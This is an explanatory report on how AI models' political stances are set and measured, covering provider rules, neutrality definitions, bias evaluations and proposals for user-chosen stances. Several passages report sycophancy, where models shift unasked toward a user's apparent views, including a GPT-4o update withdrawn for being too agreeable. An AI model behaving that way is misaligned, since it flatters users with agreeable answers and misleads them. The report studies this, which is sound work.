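# Steering an AI Model's Political Stance: User Instructions, System Prompts and Provider Neutrality

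## What sets a model's political stance, and what "neutral" can mean

An AI model's political stance is the position its answers express on a political question. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Hundreds of millions of people use these assistants, and many ask them about politics. Providers, the companies that train the models and set their basic rules, often describe their products as neutral or balanced.

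A model writes a new answer for each user, and the answer can change with the instructions that precede the conversation, what the user has revealed, and how the question is worded. Steering means changing a model's stance by explicit instruction, without retraining it. The model's default is how it answers when nobody has given it political instructions or told it anything about the user.

### From training to the message

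Training settles much of a model's answer to a question like "Should abortion be legal?" months before a user asks it. In pre-training, the provider has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is poor at answering questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a base model that, when asked "What is the capital of France?", is likely to continue with a question about Germany. Asked about abortion, it might produce more survey questions or an argument from a forum. This makes its political lean hard to measure. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that base models scored near the centre on political-orientation tests and mildly left on three measures of the text they wrote. The conversational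 models built on such bases leaned further left. This suggests that later training adds to the lean, though Rozado warned that the incoherence of base models may hide some of their lean.

The later training, or post-training, has two main steps. Instruction tuning shows the model pairs of prompts and good replies, and as few as a thousand pairs can teach it that a question calls for an answer. In preference training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and annotators rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the provider adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. For the abortion question, the candidates might include a plain yes, a summary of the arguments and a polite refusal, and somebody has to decide which comes first. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for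 Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people with power over the annotators, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data, often choose which values to favour.

Preference training can also produce accommodation, an unrequested shift towards the user's apparent views that researchers call sycophancy. People who rate answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model, trained to score well, learns to agree. If a user mentions having marched against abortion, a sympathetic answer resembles the answers that scored well in training. Timoneda connects sycophancy to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Past some point, training a model to please its raters makes its answers worse by the standard the ratings were supposed to capture. Providers can limit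 the tendency. In Timoneda's experiment, registered in July 2026, all six systems (among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3) went along with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, but their behaviour on abortion varied widely. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy, since every system is able to accommodate. An outsider usually cannot tell which step of training or deployment produced a given behaviour.

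Providers write down part of that policy, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. The Model Spec contains the clearest public account of which instructions override others. In the October 2025 version, every instruction has a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nothing overrides them. Below them, in descending order, are system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or type of user; developer instructions; user instructions; and guidelines, which are weak defaults. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for an operator, a business or agency that builds a product on a provider's model. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged the order of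 authority fundamentally unchanged.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can read it | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Provider | Anyone, as far as the provider publishes them | Nothing |
| Provider's system message | Provider | Often neither operator nor user | The fixed rules |
| Operator's system prompt | Operator | The operator, usually not the user | Both layers above |
| User's saved instructions and messages | User | The user | All three layers above |
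| Provider's overridable defaults | Provider | Anyone, as far as the provider publishes them | An instruction from the operator or the user |

Political neutrality belongs in the bottom row. OpenAI gives the example of a request to debate politics, where staying neutral conflicts with helping the user explore ideas freely. It settles such conflicts with defaults so that operators can change the model's behavior. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the section asking for an objective point of view was a user-level default in the February 2025 version. Under that rule, a user can set objectivity aside by writing "argue for legal abortion", but not merely by sounding like a supporter of it.

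The operator instructs the model through a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. A Catholic charity could build a help line on a commercial model and tell it to answer in line with Church teaching, while a reproductive-health clinic could give the same model different instructions. The model would answer the abortion question differently for each, and the person asking would probably not know why. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of system prompts and that operators may be unaware of OpenAI's own. These prompts can strongly affect a model's political stance. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested twelve political personas on seven models in May 2026. The persona accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in scores on the two main axes, and the choice of model accounted for under 3 percent.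 Providers also use system prompts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating its system prompt.

Users can save standing instructions on a settings page, and many assistants also remember past conversations. Memory is evidence about the user rather than an instruction from them, so its place in the hierarchy is less obvious. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on how memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to the user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request, and should use the information silently or naturally where it can. A user may therefore see no sign that an old conversation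 has influenced an answer about, for example, abortion.

The last input is the user's message, and its language alone can affect the answer. Timoneda cites earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers on abortion when asked in Polish or Swedish. Some products also add a classifier that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters the answer before the user sees it.

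### Questionnaires and open-ended answers

Researchers measure stance in two main ways. In a forced-choice questionnaire, such as the Political Compass, the model picks from a fixed set of replies to each statement. Bućan and colleagues used 70 statements with five possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They scored the replies from −2 to 2 and combined the scores into positions on four axes, including economics and society. In an open-ended test, the model writes as it would for a user, and people or another model judge the text.

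The methods can disagree because they give the model different tasks. Many assistants respond to questions about abortion by surveying the arguments, but a questionnaire that requires a single label doesn't allow that answer. In an influential 2024 paper, Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently in open-ended settings, and that changing the wording or answer format could shift a model's apparent position. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

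Averaging scores for open-ended answers can hide differences in how models behave. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), coders typically place a refusal at the midpoint. An average of 5 can therefore come from a model that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer, or one that tells liberals abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should not. Timoneda uses this example to argue that an average is not very informative unless the test also varies the user.

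Studies using either method usually find that defaults lean left. Stray, Yang and colleagues ran the largest recent test on human readers, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026). They took 200 questions on 20 disputed American issues from Reddit posts, collected the models' default answers, and had 7,434 Americans rate a sample of responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's defaults earned an average approval of 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Llama Maverick showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok 4.1 showed almost none. The lean varies by issue. Most of the models' defaults got higher approval from conservatives on school vouchers, and Grok's got higher approval from liberals on abortion. These figures measure approval of the answers rather than the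 positions the answers take, but they show the same general direction as the questionnaires.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

A model can lean politically only relative to some neutral point, and people who call a model neutral may mean any of four things.

The simplest meaning of "neutral" is taking no position. A model fully meets this definition if it says "I don't have a view on that" or describes the debate without endorsing either side. Both responses count as refusals in this report.

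A stricter meaning of "neutral" requires the model to present every side. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defines neutral writing as laying out every side of a disputed question without stating or implying that any one is correct. He adds that giving each side equal space seems fair at first but isn't always fair.

Neutrality can also mean treating opposing requests alike, which is often called even-handedness. If one user wants an essay for legal abortion and another wants an essay against it, the model should help both equally well and equally willingly. Both essays may be entirely one-sided. A tester has to compare the two, because neither essay alone can show whether the model is even-handed.

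The fourth meaning looks to the audience: a neutral answer is one that opposing groups approve of equally. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposed it under the name "maximum equal approval", and Stray and colleagues later made it precise. Take a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, and let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval scores that the two sides give it. First discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side at no cost to the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P(*x*). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

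*y*\* = arg min over *y* in P(*x*) of |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

Without the first step, an answer that both sides detested equally would count as neutral. Grok's default answers show why the step is needed. The two sides approved of them almost equally, at 0.61 and 0.60, but the answers reached the frontier on only 5 percent of the issues, because another answer could usually have pleased one side more without displeasing the other.

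An invented answer to the abortion question shows how the meanings come apart:

> Supporters of legal abortion argue that a woman has the right to decide what happens to her body, and that bans drive some women to unsafe procedures. Opponents argue that a fetus is a human life, and that the law should protect it as it protects any other. The disagreement depends on moral questions that evidence alone cannot settle.

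The invented answer takes no position and gives each side a recognisable case. Suppose 70 percent of supporters approve of it but only 45 percent of opponents do, and some of the opponents who disapprove object to seeing the other case made at all. If a different answer would have narrowed that gap without leaving the frontier, this one fails the fourth test. Stray and colleagues' survey found something like this reaction. Their balanced answers, which gave each side a paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs, did best overall, coming closest to the neutral point on 60 percent of the issues. But on abortion, conservative approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one written from the conservative side, compared with an average loss of under 10 points across all issues. The invented answer also doesn't show whether the model is even-handed, because the same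 model might write a fluent essay for one side and a grudging one for the other.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that bias in the training data, in the algorithms and in users' own interactions rules out true neutrality, and that it would not always be desirable. They still think it is worth approximating, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

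Researchers have also studied how one model should serve people whose values differ. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. Under steerable pluralism, it can adopt whichever of many value perspectives somebody requests. Under distributional pluralism, its answers to a repeated question match the spread of opinion in a given population, so if 60 percent of a country favours legal abortion, about 60 percent of the answers do too.

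### Three views of what should follow

These ideas underlie three competing proposals. The first is that the provider should keep a neutral default and be accountable for it. The second is that the user should choose the stance, which puts steerable pluralism into practice. The third is that government should set rules on ideological defaults. The White House took a step in that direction in July 2025, when it required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI.

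The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on how models behave. If a paragraph of instructions reliably moves a model from one end of the political spectrum to the other, users can choose its stance, and a rule about defaults affects only those who leave the settings alone. It then matters how many people do that and whether the default still shapes what they read. If models also shift towards a user's views without being asked, some people are getting a partisan assistant they never chose, whatever the official default is. Both a provider's promise of neutrality and a government's demand for it need a test that gives the same result when the prompt changes.

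## The case for a neutral default kept by the provider

People who disagree about politics are better off if they share some sources of information that all of them trust. If two neighbours on opposite sides of a vote on school vouchers ask the same assistant what vouchers would cost, and both believe the answer, they can move on to arguing about whether the cost is worth it. Stray and colleagues defend neutrality on this ground. They draw on the study of mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties, and they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several rivals each trusted by one camp. They accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy, and ask only that a number of widely used models be broadly trusted. They also concede that a mediator with open ties to one side can sometimes succeed, so trust may not require neutrality.

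The provider has the best claim to maintain a neutral default because it is the only party that works on the model itself. Operators and users write instructions for their own products and accounts, but they can't retrain the model or see how it treats other people. A provider can compare answers across many conversations, correct a political lean in training, and publish a rule that outsiders can hold it to. It also has a commercial motive. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this works only if they trust it to be objective.

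A neutral default also restrains the provider. A company whose assistant reaches hundreds of millions of people could push its own politics on all of them, and a public rule against doing so gives critics something to cite if it tries. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant, who helps people reach their own decisions and avoids steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further and objects to concentrating control of AI in a few hands. But a handful of companies control the leading models, so the argument depends on what they have promised and whether anyone can check that they keep those promises.

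### What the providers have promised

OpenAI's current rules date from 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the company's announcements, lists no later revision up to 24 November. That revision removed most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance but kept objectivity among the stronger defaults. Newsroom America reports that users and operators can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

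OpenAI's February 2025 version divides the subject into separate rules. In Mowshowitz's list, one user-level default is objectivity, and another is that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Together they keep the model objective until somebody asks for a side, and then it can present any side. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so context alone can override it. In a children's homework app, for instance, the context could keep the model away from abortion without an explicit ban. The list also has a rule, outside the user-level ones, against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

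In the October 2025 version, OpenAI barred everyone from using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also promised that personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, would not override any principle above the level of a guideline. User-level defaults such as objectivity rank above guidelines, so ChatGPT's memory of a user's politics should not tilt its answers. Mowshowitz found these red-line principles unchanged in the 2026 revision.

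OpenAI encourages operators to follow the promise about consumer products but does not require it. Since an operator's instructions outrank the user's, an operator can remove the objective default and prevent the user from restoring it. If the Catholic charity described earlier tells its help line to answer in line with Church teaching, that instruction takes precedence over a caller's request for an objective view. OpenAI justifies this on the grounds that operators who restrict their users too much are likely to lose business and that anyone can use ChatGPT directly. Both reasons depend on users noticing the restriction, which they may not do if they cannot see the system prompt.

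Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides and so keeps some opinions private. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms rather than loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. When asked, it should be able to make the case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if one political side dislikes the answer. Operators can adjust the default within Anthropic's limits, for example for debate practice, and users can adjust it within the operator's limits.

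The other large providers have published less. Google's guidance for Gemini favours giving several perspectives on subjective topics. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted a model that could articulate both sides of a contentious issue, and reported that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7 percent to under 2 percent. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok. Its July 2025 prompt for Grok 4 allowed the model to ignore a user's restrictions and take a non-partisan view if the user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, let an explicit request override the neutral default.

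### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the written rule is a poor guide to what a user will get. Its bias evaluation, published in October 2025, was an attempt to measure the difference. OpenAI chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, which gave about 500 prompts. The five versions run from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative wording. On abortion, the neutral version might ask what the main arguments are, while a charged one might ask why politicians want to control women's bodies, or why they allow the killing of babies. The model answers each prompt, and a second model grades the answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

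- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's own words in scare quotes
- escalating, which means matching or amplifying the political heat of the question
- expressing a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the question called for several
- refusing to engage with a political question without a good reason

By this measure GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. It stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, especially those with a liberal charge. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Because that total includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and code, the share of political answers with signs of bias must be higher.

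Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for stricter gun laws and one against them. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A grading model judges whether the tested model helped equally well with both requests. If one request produced three careful paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair fails. The grading model also records whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

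Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent) and Grok 4 (96 percent) but above GPT-5 (89 percent) and Llama 4 (66 percent). Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader, so it graded its own answers as well as its competitors', though Anthropic checked a sample with other graders. A model can score high for even-handedness even if its answers leave out opposing views entirely. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28 percent.

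These scores are a year old, and the products have changed since. OpenAI retired even GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 to developers in November, according to Releasebot. Outsiders have also criticized the methods. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* objects that OpenAI gave little detail on how it developed its 500 prompts and no way to reproduce the work. Anthropic did release its prompts and grading instructions. Stray and colleagues object more broadly that the companies, including Meta, measure slant only along the American liberal–conservative line and do not ask people what they think of the answers.

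As Timoneda points out, both companies' tests consist of single exchanges and vary the slant of the prompt but not the user. A charged question hints at the asker's politics, but a tester cannot tell whether the model reacted to the wording or to the person. To separate the two, the tester would have to keep the question fixed and change what the user had said beforehand. A model could pass both tests and still treat conservatives and liberals differently once it had information about their politics, as Timoneda found that some models do.

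### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues left the judgement to readers. For each of their 20 issues, they found a standard survey question, such as "Should abortion be legal?", that sorts people into a "for" side and an "against" side. Their 200 Reddit questions include ten on each issue, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against. Every question received eight answers. Five were the models' defaults, and GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, which were one from each side's perspective and the balanced one.

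For each of four issues, the 7,434 participants gave their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". This produced 208,152 ratings in all. Each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 readers on average, so the results are more reliable for a model's average than for any single answer.

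Under the definition of maximum equal approval given earlier, the neutral answer is the one on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores. More generally, the definition replaces the gap with a function *f* that measures imbalance. This can be the difference between the scores, their ratio, or the negative of the lower score, so that minimising *f* makes the less satisfied side as satisfied as possible. In theory the choice makes no difference. Small changes of wording can shift approval slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous line. If some answers on it please one side more and others please the other side more, the line must pass through exactly one point of equal approval, which all three versions of *f* select.

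In practice a researcher has only a few answers to choose from. Suppose readers score three replies to a question about abortion:

| Candidate | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for legal abortion | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| B: gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| C: declines to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

C has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer B to C, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on the frontier because supporters prefer A and opponents prefer B. Of those two, B has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer.

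Now add a fourth candidate, D, with scores of 0.60 among supporters and 0.63 among opponents. D is on the frontier because opponents like it slightly more than B. The difference rule selects D because its gap is only 0.03, even though its approval is eight points lower than B's among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. The rule that protects the less satisfied side still selects B, whose lower score is 0.62 against D's 0.60. That rule is closer to the earlier wording from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was to choose the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. Stray and colleagues used the difference rule and found that the other rules gave similar results on their data.

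The averages over all 20 issues were as follows. The last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer came out as the neutral one.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
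| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answers left an average gap of under 5 percent. Each side approved of them only about 6 points less than answers written from its own perspective, and 21 points more than answers written from the opposing perspective. This is a good tradeoff for a provider that has to serve both sides with one default. Readers also seem to separate fairness from agreement, since ratings of fairness fell by 2 percent at most when the answer went from one-sided to balanced.

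Balanced answers did worse on some issues than the average suggests. Conservatives' approval fell sharply on abortion, and liberals had a smaller loss of 14 points on shifting police funding to social services. Readers also liked answers to charged questions less than answers to neutral ones, and people who are angry about an issue are presumably the hardest to keep on a shared source. Some readers rejected balance itself, including one who complained of an answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But such reactions were rare. Readers gave very low ratings to 4 percent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 percent of defaults and 14 percent of one-sided answers.

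Stray and colleagues infer that balanced models could win wide use even among partisans. Their study design only partly supports this. Each participant read one answer per issue and never had to choose between a balanced assistant and one that favored their side, so we can't tell from a 6-point loss in approval how many people would switch. Approval did correlate with willingness to use the model again, but saying so in a paid survey is easier than staying with an assistant that keeps presenting the other side.

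### Whether an approximation is good enough

Critics of provider neutrality often argue that it doesn't exist. Fisher and colleagues agree that full neutrality is impossible, because even a moderate position is political, but they recommend approximating it. Brookings lists some of their methods: a model can decline political questions, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label a biased answer as biased. Fisher and colleagues also suggest that a market with many openly different models might be balanced as a whole.

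If neutrality comes in degrees, the objection that it can't be reached perfectly gives providers no reason to stop reducing a model's lean. Stray and colleagues found a gap of 12 points between the two sides in GPT 5.4's default answers and a gap of 1 point in its balanced answers, with only the instructions changed.

It is harder to decide what to approximate, because the methods conflict. Refusal brings a model closer to taking no position, but it leaves the user without an answer and can fall well short of maximum approval. A model may also abandon its refusal. When Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, most of those that refused gave in after one or two reminders to pick an option, although Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined. A provider also cannot aim for a model that never changes anyone's mind because, as Stray and colleagues point out, such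 a model would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade the user.

Presenting all reasonable viewpoints requires somebody to decide which ones are reasonable. Stray and colleagues propose that if an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have its position represented. With room for five, the answer would include a view held by a fifth of the public, however weak the provider finds its arguments. This rule takes the choice away from the company's staff, but it also admits views that are popular and false. The researchers chose policy questions about values rather than disputed facts, so their results do not show how serious that problem is. They expect readers on the other side to give misleading arguments low approval, but they have not tested this. On a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, equal approval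 and accuracy could easily conflict, and Anthropic's constitution favors accuracy.

Another objection to equal approval, from the left, is that treating two sides alike when one has more power helps preserve the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues answer that a minority gains when its approval counts as much as the majority's, that favouring the weaker side would drive the other away from the shared source, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. They allow that unequal weights may sometimes be right. A provider that adopts equal approval has therefore taken a position on a political question, as Fisher and colleagues would predict, but many opponents could accept that position, and an approximation of neutrality can't offer much more.

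A neutral default helps only as long as the provider keeps it. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, the version released the next day named low fertility rates instead. Musk announced that change publicly, but a provider can make the same kind of change without telling anyone, and Timoneda notes that no outside body currently checks the political content of these systems. The case for a provider's default is therefore strongest where the company publishes its rule, lets outsiders run the test, and repeats the test with each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of this.

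## The case for letting users choose the stance

Supporters of user choice doubt that any default is neutral, because the people who train a model must favour some values over others. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) call the result the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Providers have mostly relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, working under guidelines from a few developers, so deciding which values a model should have also means deciding whose values to use. On this view, a company that advertises a neutral setting has made a political choice for its users without telling them, and the honest course is to let users choose for themselves.

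Supporters also appeal to freedom. Kirk and colleagues compare the question to content moderation, where some scholars argue that users should control what they see, apart from the most harmful and illegal material, even if others find it offensive. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023), OpenAI similarly said that each user should be able to customise AI "up to limits defined by society", and accepted that this would produce answers its own staff strongly disagreed with. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A devout user who asks an assistant to hold her to her faith's teaching is still directing her own life, but she would not be if the company had decided on this for her own good.

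### Steerable pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) turned this view into something engineers can test. They object that preference training fits a model to the average rater and treats disagreement as noise. If six raters in ten prefer an answer sympathetic to legal abortion, the training treats the other four raters' preferences as error.

Their alternative starts with a set *A* of attributes that somebody might want a model to reflect, such as a political philosophy, a culture or a single value. Given a question *x* and one attribute *a*, the model *M* produces an answer *M*(*x*, *a*). The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if its answer faithfully reflects the attribute, meaning that it is consistent with *a* or follows from it. A model can meet this definition for one set of attributes but not another, since it might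 argue well as a utilitarian but badly as a Christian democrat.

Faithfulness is easier to judge for a doctrine than for a group of people. The instruction "Answer according to Catholic teaching" has a fairly definite result on abortion, but American Catholics disagree on the issue, so a model told to "answer as an American Catholic would" would misrepresent many of them if it always gave the Church's position. Similarly, a conservative pastor and a conservative bond trader may vote the same way and want quite different answers on payday lending. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) contains the related criticism that researchers on pluralism have said too little about how values are socially organised and contested.

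Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built one version of such a model. The user's values enter as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. In one of the two tests there are six of them, taken from a psychological theory of moral judgement: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The method, few-shot comparative regression, does not write an answer. It chooses among answers that already exist, as follows:

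1. For each value, a language model receives a definition, a scoring scale and five similar questions with the scores filled in. These are the "few-shot" examples.
2. The model reads all the candidate answers together, so that it can compare them, and gives each one a score for that value after writing out its reasons. The researchers can repeat this step five times and average the scores.
3. A formula selects the answer whose scores are closest to the user's numbers.

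If *v*(*x*, *y*) is the list of scores for answer *y* and *a* is the user's list, the selected answer is

*y*\* = arg min over *y* of ‖*v*(*x*, *y*) − *a*‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a user sets care at 0.5 and authority at 1. An answer that scores 0.8 for care and 0.3 for authority is √(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.76, from the target. An answer that scores 0.4 and 0.8 is only 0.22 away, so the formula selects it.

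The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One contained moral questions from the forum AskReddit, with chatbot answers that human annotators had labelled. The other was labelled for five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if the human labels also put that answer closest to the target. For comparison, the researchers described the same target in a system prompt and let the model choose directly.

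| Test | Model | Target in the system prompt | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Answer qualities | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Answer qualities | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so these scores are modest, especially on moral values. The models are also old and small by current standards. In Bućan and colleagues' test, a plain system prompt moved newer models between broad political positions, though a broad position is a less precise target than an exact mixture of six values.

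Adams and colleagues found that the prompted models did noticeably worse when the target was low on every value, which matters more for user choice than the scores do. Training had made these models prefer answers that score high. The scoring method did about equally well at both extremes, since the model only described the answers and the formula chose among them. A user could also read the model's scores and the reasons behind them, and object if its idea of "authority" differed from their own. But nobody has tried the method on party politics or with real users, and it runs more slowly than a prompt.

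### A stance the user declares

A model can learn a user's politics by asking or by guessing. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues for asking in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. He imagines someone who asks ChatGPT whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, then presses it to say what they should think. A model that personalises its answer without telling the user would search their history, find sympathy for trans rights, and make the best case against restriction. The user may never hear that several European countries have tightened their guidelines. Hall proposes that the model offer a menu of perspectives, such as an LGBTQ+ rights lens and a conservative social values lens, and let the user pick one.

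Hall mainly argues that people's intentions are too unstable to guess. Someone asking a political question may be undecided, angry or just testing the model, and a model that tries to work out what they want to hear will increasingly agree with them. He points to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company quickly withdrew after users found the model too agreeable. People also become suspicious when they discover that a system has been secretly guessing what they want, as happened with social media feeds. And a guess based on what people enjoy may miss what they would choose on reflection. In research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Hall found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. This is consistent with Stray and colleagues' finding that balanced answers led to a small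 loss of approval.

Kirk and colleagues add that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers a user's traits instead of asking. They also warn that asking takes effort from users, which may fall most heavily on minorities whom the default serves badly, and that a system which keeps adjusting to a user's explicit ratings can narrow what that user sees.

Hall built a rough prototype as a web app. The user asks a political question and first gets a neutral answer from Google's Gemini, working under instructions that Hall drew from the published guidance for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The user can then choose an openly ideological answer from a menu. Each persona on it is a different prompt to the same model, with simple instructions and a list of recommended reading. For a commercial chatbot, he sketches three designs:

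| Design | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | An ordinary answer, then an offer of a partisan analysis | Users may seldom accept |
| Side by side | Several political answers at once | More to read, and somebody must pick the perspectives |
| Marketplace | A choice of persona before any political conversation | Most conversations aren't political, and users may forget what they chose |

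Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, favour showing several personas at once. They argue that a single confident voice lets readers avoid comparing views. They concede that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings rather than by watching people use them. Hall has no user data either, so the case for offering users a choice of stances, rather than having the model guess their preference without telling them, rests on reasoning and on evidence that models are sycophantic.

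### An assistant that speaks for its user

The case for letting users choose the stance is strongest when the assistant works on their behalf. A parent who supports school vouchers and asks for a letter to her state senator wants the best version of her own case, as she would from a speechwriter, rather than a survey of the debate. Sorensen and colleagues list writing assistance among the main uses of steerable models for this reason.

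In economists' terms, a user who asks an assistant to write a letter is a principal delegating a task to an agent. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, apply this idea to chatbots and note that the principal often cannot judge the agent's competence or bias before relying on it. Declaring a stance removes some of that uncertainty, because the user knows which side the assistant is supposed to be on. An undeclared lean can spoil the letter and can also influence the user's own views. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a 2023 experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their views on a policy issue.

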